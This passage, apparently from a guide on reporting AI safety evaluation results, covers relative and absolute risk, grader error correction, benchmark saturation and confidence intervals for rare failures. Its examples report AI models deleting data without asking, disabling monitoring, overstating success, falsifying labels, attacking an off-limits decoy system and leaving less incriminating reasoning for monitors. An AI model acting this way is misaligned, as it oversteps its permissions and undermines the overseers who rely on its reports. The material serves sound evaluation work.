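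Critics replied that the absolute reduction depends not only on the vaccine but also on how much virus was circulating and how long researchers followed the participants. Only 0.88% of the placebo group fell ill during the trial. If the vaccine still prevented 95% of cases in a longer outbreak that infected 10% of unvaccinated people, the absolute reduction would be 9.5 points, and preventing one case would take about 11 vaccinations instead of 119. A reader who took 0.84% as a fixed property of the vaccine would badly underestimate its benefit in such an outbreak.

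The critics were right about that, but their argument is really against using the trial's baseline for everyone. A person deciding whether to get vaccinated still needs an absolute number, based on their own risk of infection:

absolute difference = baseline × relative reduction

The relative reduction is the better number for applying the trial's result to another population, provided that it stays roughly constant. But people need the absolute difference to know how much they stand to gain, and that figure applies only to a stated group over a stated period.

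A benefit that is small for each person can be large for a population. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* cites a review that linked eating plenty of fruit and vegetables to a 49% lower risk of colorectal cancer. With a baseline risk of 2%, each person's risk falls by less than 1 percentage point. But if the diet causes the reduction, it could prevent about 680,000 cases a year worldwide.

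Medical reporting guidelines now recommend giving both relative and absolute effects. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomized trials, has recommended both for yes-or-no outcomes since 2010, including in its 2025 revision. Cochrane reviews follow GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, whose summary tables show the relative effect beside the expected number of events with and without treatment. By that standard, the Astra system card does well on severity-3 coding flags, where it gives counts and rates for both models, but worse on coding deception, where its text reports only that Sol's rate was four times as high.

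### From a failure rate to a number of failures

OpenAI says Astra receives "roughly half as many" severe coding flags as Sol, but it gives the rates in the full system card and not in the public safety overview. The rates are about 63 severe flags per 100,000 tasks for Astra and about 135 for Sol, which supports OpenAI's description of the overall prevalence as "very low".

These rates are low, but the number of failures also depends on how much people use the model:

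new failures / old failures = failure-rate ratio × growth in use

Suppose a company runs a million coding tasks a month, and its model takes a severe misaligned action in 0.135% of them, or 1,350 tasks. A new model halves the rate, but the company triples its use. It now has 2,025 severe actions in 3 million tasks a month, 50% more than before. With the actual ratio of Astra's 34 flags to Sol's 73, total failures would exceed the old total if use grew to more than 2.15 times its original level.

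At the same level of use, the old model would have taken 4,050 severe actions, so the higher total doesn't mean that switching to the new model made the company less safe. But the people who clean up after the model will deal with 2,025 incidents instead of 1,350, so "half as many" would be a poor guide to staffing. The failure rate itself could also rise if employees trust the new model more and give it riskier tasks.

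Even a very small rate can mean a large number of people when the user base is large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. This figure measures distress among users, not how often the model responded badly.

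To estimate the number of bad responses, we would need the model's failure rate in ordinary conversations of this kind. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, in which 9.9% of messages broke policy, doesn't provide that rate. The test used adversarial simulated users, counted messages instead of people, and was built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled poorly. Multiplying 9.9% by 1.2 million to get about 119,000 bad responses would therefore be meaningless.

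The same problem arises with Astra's 3.0% failure rate on simulated workplace tasks. A company with 100,000 tasks a month might expect 3,000 leaks, unauthorized purchases and other unintended outcomes. But OpenAI deliberately gave those tasks ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. If *h* is the share of a company's tasks that are as hard as the test, then:

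overall failure rate = *h* × failure rate on hard tasks + (1 − *h*) × failure rate on other tasks

Suppose Astra fails on 3% of the hard tasks and 0.001% of the others. If one task in 1,000 is hard, the company should expect about 4 failures a month. If one in 20 is hard, it should expect about 151. The test provides only the 3%, so the company has to estimate the share of hard tasks and the failure rate on the others from a sample of its own tasks.

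OpenAI's simulation of coding work comes closer to giving a usable rate because it starts from real tasks. But OpenAI describes it as more informative about use inside the company than about use by customers, whose tasks differ. The simulation also generates only the final turn of each conversation, so a customer can't treat 0.063% as the rate for an agent's full day of work.

### Weighting failures by severity

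Adding up failures treats them all as equally bad, but they rarely are. OpenAI's examples of severity-3 behavior include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling a monitoring system, while milder flags often involve a model overstating its success. A lab can account for this difference by multiplying the number of failures at each severity level by a weight and adding the results. The next table does this for the coding simulation, with a weight of 1 for each task flagged at severity 1 or 2. Sol had about 10,551 such tasks and Astra had about 7,384.

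| Weight of a severity-3 flag | Sol's total | Astra's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,624 | 7,418 | 30% |
| 100 | 17,851 | 10,784 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83,551 | 41,384 | 50% |

Astra is better with any positive weights, because it received fewer flags in both groups. The weights affect only the size of the improvement, which lies between 30% and 53%.

When mild and severe failures move in opposite directions, whether there was an improvement can depend on the weights. Suppose an old model causes 1,000 mild failures and 10 severe ones, and a new model causes 500 mild failures and 20 severe ones. With equal weights, the total falls by 49%. If a severe failure is 50 times as bad as a mild one, the two models are equally harmful, and if it is 100 times as bad, the new model does 25% more harm. A lab that reports a weighted total should also publish the counts at each severity level,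 so that readers who disagree with its weights can substitute their own.

Weighting failures by severity cannot account for failures that a test was too small to find. Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so severity 4 adds nothing to either model's total, whatever weight we give it. An action that a model takes once in a million tasks would probably not appear in a sample of 54,218, but a company that ran 10 million tasks could expect to see it about ten times.

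## When graders and answer keys make mistakes

A published failure rate is the share of responses that a grader labeled as failures, and graders make mistakes. The grader may be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or another language model. If it wrongly fails 1% of good responses, even a model that never fails will have a recorded failure rate of 1%. As models approach that rate, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of their recorded failures.

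### Why a perfect model would score below 100%

Some answer keys contain errors. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used machine-learning test sets. A 2025 paper introduced "platinum benchmarks", cleaned-up versions of 15 popular tests for language models, and found that leading models still made real mistakes on simple questions.

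Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions. A model that always answers correctly will score 97%. If a new model's true error rate is 1% and the old one's was 2%, their measured error rates will be 3.97% and 4.94%, a reduction of about 20% instead of 50%. This assumes that a model's wrong answers never match the faulty key. A model could score above 97% only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

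Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) found that scores on ambiguous tasks such as writing tend to level off well below 100%, while scores on mathematics with checkable answers level off near 100%. Automatic checks can also be too strict. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed.

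Language models used as graders add their own errors. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to look for problems such as false claims and unsafe advice. In six months, 2.5 million checks flagged 140,000 failures, but a second model did not confirm 94% of them. If the second model was right every time, the flagged rate of 5.6% should have been about 0.3%.

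MagicSchool also saw its pass rate for factual accuracy drop from 97% to 11% in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the model that did the grading. The product had not become less accurate. A lab that graded its old model before such an upgrade and its new model afterwards would mostly be comparing the graders.

OpenAI found grader errors in two of its safety tests for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI attributed some of the failures to grader errors and the rest to a real regression. On a test of images related to self-harm, staff checked the failures by hand and found that some were false alarms.

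### How grader error changes the reduction

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Adding the real failures it catches to its false alarms gives the rate that a lab observes:

observed failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

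Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and a new model halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%. The observed rates are:

- old model: 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%
- new model: 0.90 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89%

The lab would report a 32% reduction instead of 50%. The next table applies the same grader to three true halvings.

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate | Reported reduction | False alarms among the new model's flags |
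|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 18.8% to 9.9% | 47% | 9% |
| 2% to 1% | 2.78% to 1.89% | 32% | 52% |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 1.18% to 1.09% | 8% | 92% |

The observed rate can't fall below 1%, because that is how often the grader flags a perfect model. Even if the new model had eliminated every failure, the observed rate would have fallen only from 2.78% to 1%, an apparent reduction of 64%.

The absolute difference suffers much less. We can rewrite the formula as:

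observed failure rate = false-positive rate + *J* × true rate

Here *J* is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.89. When we subtract one model's observed rate from the other's, the false-positive rate cancels, so the observed difference is always 89% of the true difference.

Missed failures have the opposite effect. If a grader has no false positives but misses half of each model's failures, both observed rates are half their true values. The ratio of the failure rates is still correct, but the absolute difference is half its true size. False positives are therefore a bigger concern than missed failures for a lab that wants an accurate relative reduction, as long as the grader misses the same share of failures for both models.

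One way to reduce false alarms is to run the grader several times and count a failure only if every run flags it. With three independent runs, the grader in the example would have a sensitivity of 73% and almost no false positives, and the reported reduction would be 50%. Real runs are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% to 49% when MagicSchool used panels of up to five runs, narrower definitions of failure, and a grading model chosen for each test. The new graders also caught all 570 severe failures that Rohlfs and colleagues invented to test them. Those failures were deliberately obvious, so the graders may still miss subtle ones.

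False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail at least once in 14% of 15-attempt attacks and 63% of 100-attempt attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) notes that both the model and the grader have to be robust when an attacker gets many attempts.

Sometimes the published rates limit how much false positives could have affected the result. On OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, the observed failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.21%, or the grader would have flagged Astra more often. If the grader treated both models alike, the true reduction was therefore between 94% and 100%.

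### When the grader misses more of one model's failures

A grader with the same error rates for both models can make a relative reduction look too small, but not too large. The reduction can look too large if the grader misses a larger share of the new model's failures than of the old model's. Suppose a grader with no false positives catches 90% of the old model's failures but only 45% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model's mistakes are more plausible. If the true failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls from 1.8% to 0.45%, a reduction of 75% instead of 50%. If the true rate stays at 2%, the observed rate still falls by half, from 1.8% to 0.9%.

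*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that grading errors can reverse such a comparison. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when another language model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma seemed 12.7 points less accurate. The grader's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The paper's graders were unusually poor on biology. The error was smaller in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

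A milder version of this problem could affect OpenAI's comparison of severe misaligned actions in coding, where a monitor flagged 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's severe actions was less than 47% of its rate for Sol's, Astra actually took more of them. A gap that large seems unlikely, because the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. But a smaller gap would still make the true reduction smaller than the measured one.

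More data doesn't correct grader error. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so chance is probably not a concern. But the post gives no error rates for the monitor that flagged the issues, and without them readers can't tell whether the true reduction was larger or smaller than 71%.

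### Correcting the observed rates

If we know a grader's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89 = 2% for the old model and (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89 = 1% for the new one, which restores the 50% reduction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for tests that language models grade. People first label a sample of responses to estimate the grader's two error rates, and the lab then applies the formula to the full test.

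The denominator is the same for both models, so it cancels in their ratio, and the corrected relative reduction depends only on the observed rates and the false-positive rate. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate matters a great deal. Suppose people check 500 acceptable responses and count how many the grader wrongly flagged. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, they should find about five, but they could easily find two or eight by chance.

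| False alarms in 500 responses | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected failure rates | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.66% to 1.66% | 37% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.00% to 1.00% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 1.33% to 0.33% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.89% to below zero | Undefined |

A larger test wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the human-labeled sample. In Lee and colleagues' variance formula, this part of the uncertainty barely shrinks as the true failure rate approaches zero. Here it is about half a percentage point for each model, or half of the new model's failure rate. Following their advice on dividing up the labels would mean having people check about 16 acceptable responses for every true failure in this example.

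When failures are rare enough, a lab may do better without an automated grader. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a grader with using them to estimate the failure rate directly. By their formula, if the grader is right 95% of the time on both failures and acceptable responses, direct estimation is better once the failure rate drops below about 6%. If the grader is right 99% of the time on both, the threshold is about 1%.

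Prediction-powered inference is one of several other corrections that researchers have proposed. It starts with the grader's failure rate on all of a model's responses. People then label a sample of those responses, and the correction adds the human failure rate on that sample minus the grader's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives the Rogan–Gladen formula, but a refined version of prediction-powered inference is usually more precise.

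The choice depends on which assumption is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even if failures are much more common in the human-labeled sample than in the test, as when a lab has deliberately collected failures to check its grader. But labs are tempted to estimate the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model, which works only if those rates are the same for each model. In the biology example, Fiedler found that this shortcut widened Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

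*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability by restricting the grader's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This introduces some bias but reduces random variation. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and a version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both versions still need human labels.

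### When a benchmark stops showing progress

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with an index based on the top five scores. They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error, a measure of the random variation to expect in that gap, and call the result *R*. The index is then:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

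The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected variation, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, and older ones somewhat more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

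The study also found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 21 months older on average, so the problems may not be the cause of the saturation.

The index depends heavily on one choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n* questions. Suppose the top model scores 95% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 94%. The index is then 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. If we count all 10,000 questions, the gap is about three standard errors and the index is almost zero. They report that this choice has little effect on the ranking of benchmarks but moves most of them into a different category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular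 one is saturated.

A benchmark can also stop being useful at scores far below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of health conversations, "is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", although Astra scores only 58.3 out of 100. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the score rose by 1.8 points on HealthBench and by 12.9 on the newer HealthBench Professional. OpenAI says gains on the newer test have predicted gains on other tests much better. This is reasonable evidence of a noise ceiling, but a direct estimate of the noise would be stronger. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores in September because it had misconfigured the tests.

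### The Astra figures that changed twice

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how much a small revision can change a relative claim. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that the first archived copy of OpenAI's launch post on September 3 listed hallucination rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. A copy from 5:20 that afternoon listed 9.4% and 2%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures, which also appear in a later copy of the post.

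| Measure | Original and restored figures (12.2% to 4.2%) | Temporary figures (9.4% to 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate ratio | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Relative reduction | 66% | 79% |
| Success-rate ratio | 1.091 | 1.082 |
| Absolute difference | 8.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Odds ratio | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds difference | −1.15 | −1.63 |

The temporary figures made Astra's improvement look larger by relative reduction and odds, but slightly smaller by absolute difference and success-rate ratio. Both models' failure rates had dropped by similar amounts, 2.8 points for Sol and 2.2 for Astra. Removing false alarms from both results would have a similar effect, but other changes could too, and OpenAI gave Fortune no specific cause.

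An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the particular run. The company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. That explanation is plausible, but noise of that size undermines any precise relative claim. A few points hardly matter to a score of 60%, but they are as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. If each original figure could be off by 2 points, the reduction could be from 39% to 85%.

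Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that this is "better for their marketing". They also said that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Not every revision that day favored OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's models scored higher on HealthBench Professional after the revisions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes but wanted companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

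### How to check a grader

The most useful check is to have people review every flagged response. Suppose a lab tests each model on 10,000 prompts, and the grader from the earlier example flags 278 responses from the old model and 189 from the new one. Reviewing all 467 would remove the false alarms and leave 180 real failures for the old model and 90 for the new one, which gives the correct 50% reduction without a statistical correction.

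The lab has to review both models' flags with equal care, preferably without telling reviewers which model wrote each response. If it reviewed only the new model's flags, it would compare 90 confirmed failures with 278 unreviewed flags and report a 68% reduction. Staff could make this mistake without bad intent if they investigate only the scores that disappoint them.

People also need to review a random sample of the responses that passed, because the grader may miss more of one model's failures than of the other's. In the example, 1,000 passing responses from each model should contain about two missed failures for the old model and one for the new. If reviewers instead found two and ten, the estimated totals would be 199 and 188 failures, and most of the apparent improvement would vanish. These estimates would be rough because they rest on so few missed failures, but they would give the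 lab good reason not to announce a halving.

Labs should publish the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, with margins of error, and state whether the reported rates are raw or corrected. Fiedler recommends also reporting the difference in *J* between the models, and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or the difference is large.

Once false alarms are as common as real failures, the lab should repair or replace the benchmark. In the example, the new model's results are already past that point, with 99 false alarms and 90 real failures. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturate them. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set the criteria for revision or retirement in advance, which would make it harder for a lab to drop a test just because its new model did badly.

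Transcripts of how models solved a saturated benchmark may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts of only correctly solved tasks to predict how models would do on harder ones. When a language model compared the transcripts in pairs, the prediction error was about a fifth of what it would be if every new model were assumed to be as capable as the average earlier one. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. It also predicts only capability, so a lab would still need a harder test to find the remaining safety failures.

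## How sure one can be when failures are few

Even with a perfect grader, a measured failure rate depends partly on luck. Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails on 10 of 1,000. The maker could report half as many failures, but if the two models were equally safe, their 30 failures would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

### Why the number of failures matters most

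A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a failure-rate ratio, we calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. If the old model fails on *a* of *n*₀ prompts and the new model on *b* of *n*₁, the standard error of the logarithm (the typical size of its chance error) is:

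standard error = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₀ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₁)

For 20 and 10 failures in 1,000 prompts each:

1. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.5) = −0.693.
2. The standard error is √(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/10 − 1/1,000) = 0.385.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.447 and 0.061.
4. Converting back gives ratios of 0.24 and 1.06.

So the new model might fail 76% less often than the old one, or 6% more often.

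The number of prompts hardly affects this result. If the same 20 and 10 failures had come from 100,000 prompts each, the interval would be 0.23 to 1.07. Extra prompts narrow the interval only by producing more failures. The next table shows the interval for a measured halving of the failure rate when failures are rare.

| Failures, old and new | 95% interval for the ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
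| 10 and 5 | 0.17 to 1.46 | 83% fewer to 46% more |
| 20 and 10 | 0.23 to 1.07 | 77% fewer to 7% more |
| 100 and 50 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 30% to 64% fewer |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 44% to 55% fewer |

A large number of runs can add little precision when few of them fail. In Apollo Research's test of falsified data labels, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Despite Astra's many runs, its small number of failures accounts for most of the uncertainty in the ratio between the two rates. The interval for the reduction is still narrow, at 99.2% to 99.7%, because the rates differ so much. The same result looks less precise as a multiple, since Sol's rate could be anywhere from 120 to 360 times Astra's.

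In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra had 34 severe flags and Sol had 73, a reduction of 53% with an interval of 30% to 69%. "Roughly half as many" is a fair description. In a similar comparison, GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in Astra's family, had 42 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66, a reduction of 36% with an interval of 6% to 57%. The intervals overlap so much that the gap between 53% and 36% could easily be due to chance.

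### How many prompts a test needs

A lab can work out in advance how many prompts it needs. It usually aims for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. With the usual 5% significance level and separate prompts for each model, the number per model is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts.

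| Failure rate | Prompts per model | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

When both rates are ten times smaller, the test needs about ten times as many prompts to find roughly the same number of failures. Smaller improvements also take more prompts to detect. For example, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 17,300 prompts per model.

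*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula. In one example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is reasonable for tests of ability, where scores are often in the middle of the range. But a model that fails 2% of the time can't improve by 3 points, and a test with 1,000 prompts per model would miss a real drop from 2% to 1% more than half the time.

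### When the new model never fails

A model with a true failure rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts of a test, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

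Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events don't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule can also make a product look worse than it is, because the upper limit depends on the size of the test as well as the safety of the product. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell drug companies to use it for effects reported only after a drug goes on sale, which can make those effects seem more frequent than they are.

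*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an automated evaluator. The evaluator gave no false signals on 20 components, so the upper limit for its false-signal rate was 13.9%. The rule of three gives 15% because it is only approximate for small samples. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything below 20%, so the evaluator passed, but they didn't claim that it never gives false signals.

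The Astra system card describes a honeypot test in which OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks. OpenAI also planted a second flag, the string of text that proves a successful attack, on a system the models were not supposed to touch. Sol attacked this decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a later, slightly updated version of the test, the rates were 59.6% and zero.

OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit directly. But it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. That figure implies at least 400 cases, because one case out of fewer would round to 0.3% or more. If those cases are the runs behind the headline result, Astra's rate of attacking the decoy is probably below 0.75%.

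That limit applies only to more runs of the same kind. The test had just two decoy services, and OpenAI states that the zero result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". OpenAI expanded its discussion of this limitation on September 9, six days after publishing the card. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra did attack targets outside its assignment, which supports the warning.

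OpenAI does give the number of tests for some other zeros. Most come from its tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

| Test with no failures | Number of tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, user changes permissions during a task | 17 cases | 16% |
| Dots, misleading notifications | 151 tasks | 2.0% |
| Dots, malicious email refined after each attempt | 2,638 attempts | 0.11% |
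| Astra, falsified labels after a warning about the harm (Apollo) | 20,000 runs | 0.015% |

All four results would appear as 0% in a chart, although the highest limit is about 1,000 times the lowest. The limit for malicious emails is too low if the attempts weren't independent. The attempts came from 100 chains, and in each chain an attacker kept rewriting the same email. If we count each chain as one test, the limit is 3%.

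### Why not to claim a 100% reduction

A lab whose new model never failed in testing shouldn't report a 100% reduction as its estimate, or invert the odds ratio and call the model infinitely safer. Either would mean claiming to know that the true failure rate is zero.

A better approach is to state the smallest reduction that fits the data. Suppose both models get the same number of prompts, failures are rare, and the new model's true failure rate is *r* times the old one's. Each failure then comes from the old model with probability 1/(1 + *r*), so the chance that all *a* failures come from the old model is [1/(1 + *r*)]ᵃ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest plausible ratio:

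*r* = 20^(1/*a*) − 1

If the new model has no failures and the old one has 14, *r* is 0.24, so the lab could claim at least 76% fewer failures. If the old model has five, the lab could claim only that failures fell by at least 18%. If it has four or fewer, the lab couldn't rule out that the models are equally safe.

In the workplace tests without the confirmation policy, OpenAI reports failure rates of 0.0% for Astra in four categories. Sol's rates were 8.1% for weakening security, 2.9% for destructive actions, 0.8% for disrupting services and 0.4% for getting around restrictions. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks in each category. If it was about 500, Sol took about 14 destructive actions, which is strong evidence of an improvement. But Sol got around restrictions only about twice, and if the two models were equally safe, both failures would still be Sol's a quarter of the time.

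When a measured failure rate is at or near zero, a small chance difference can change the relative reduction a lot. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. A policy that tells a model to ask for permission is unlikely to make it disrupt more services, so the difference is probably due to chance. Yet the reduction from Sol to Astra is 100% without the policy and 70% with it.

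In the reverse case, the old model has no failures and the ratio cannot be calculated. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists several options for studies with zero events, including reporting only the absolute difference, applying a continuity correction and using Bayesian methods.

A continuity correction adds a small number, usually 0.5, to every count. If the old model failed on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on none, the corrected ratio is 0.5/10.5, or 0.048, which is a reduction of 95%. But adding 0.1 instead would give 99%, and adding 1 would give 91%. The correction makes the calculation possible, but the result depends heavily on the number added, which is arbitrary.

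A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the example gives a median reduction of 94% and a 95% interval from 60% to 99.8%. Unlike a corrected ratio alone, this shows how much uncertainty remains. The choice of prior still matters when there are no failures. For a model with no failures in 300 prompts, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.99%, while another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, gives 0.64%. A lab that uses this method should state its prior.

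### When the usual error bars fail

Most error bars on AI tests rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a failure rate, the usual interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

Miller recommends standard errors of this kind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these work badly on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model never fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the failure rate were known exactly. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did so less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same results, didn't solve the problem.

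A few hundred prompts may be far too few for a safety test. By Bowyer and colleagues' formula, the lower end of the usual interval falls below 0% whenever a large test finds fewer than four failures, however many prompts it has. With 2 failures in 1,000 prompts, that interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0.05% to 0.73%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which performed well in their simulations for single rates, differences and odds ratios. The same method works for a ratio of failure rates. We draw thousands of plausible failure rates for each model, divide the new model's by the old one's, and take the middle 95% of the results. The two papers' positions are closer than their advice makes them appear, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method for tests with thousands of questions. Their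 alternatives take almost no computing time, so a lab that expects few failures has little reason not to use them.

### Giving both models the same prompts

Labs usually give both models the same prompts, which can make a comparison more precise. If both models fail on a prompt, or neither does, that prompt gives no evidence about which is safer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the prompts on which they differ, and calculates how often equally safe models would split them at least that unevenly.

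Suppose again that the old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 10, and that both fail on 8 of the same prompts. Then 12 prompts trip only the old model and 2 trip only the new one. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. If they had no failures in common, the split would be 20 to 10, and equally safe models would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

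The prompts that both models fail still affect the size of the ratio. If *m* is the number of prompts on which exactly one model fails, the standard error of its logarithm is:

standard error = √[*m* / (*a* × *b*)]

In the example, this is √(14/200), or 0.26 instead of 0.385. The interval for the ratio narrows from 0.24–1.06 to 0.30–0.84, so the same 20 and 10 failures are now good evidence of an improvement.

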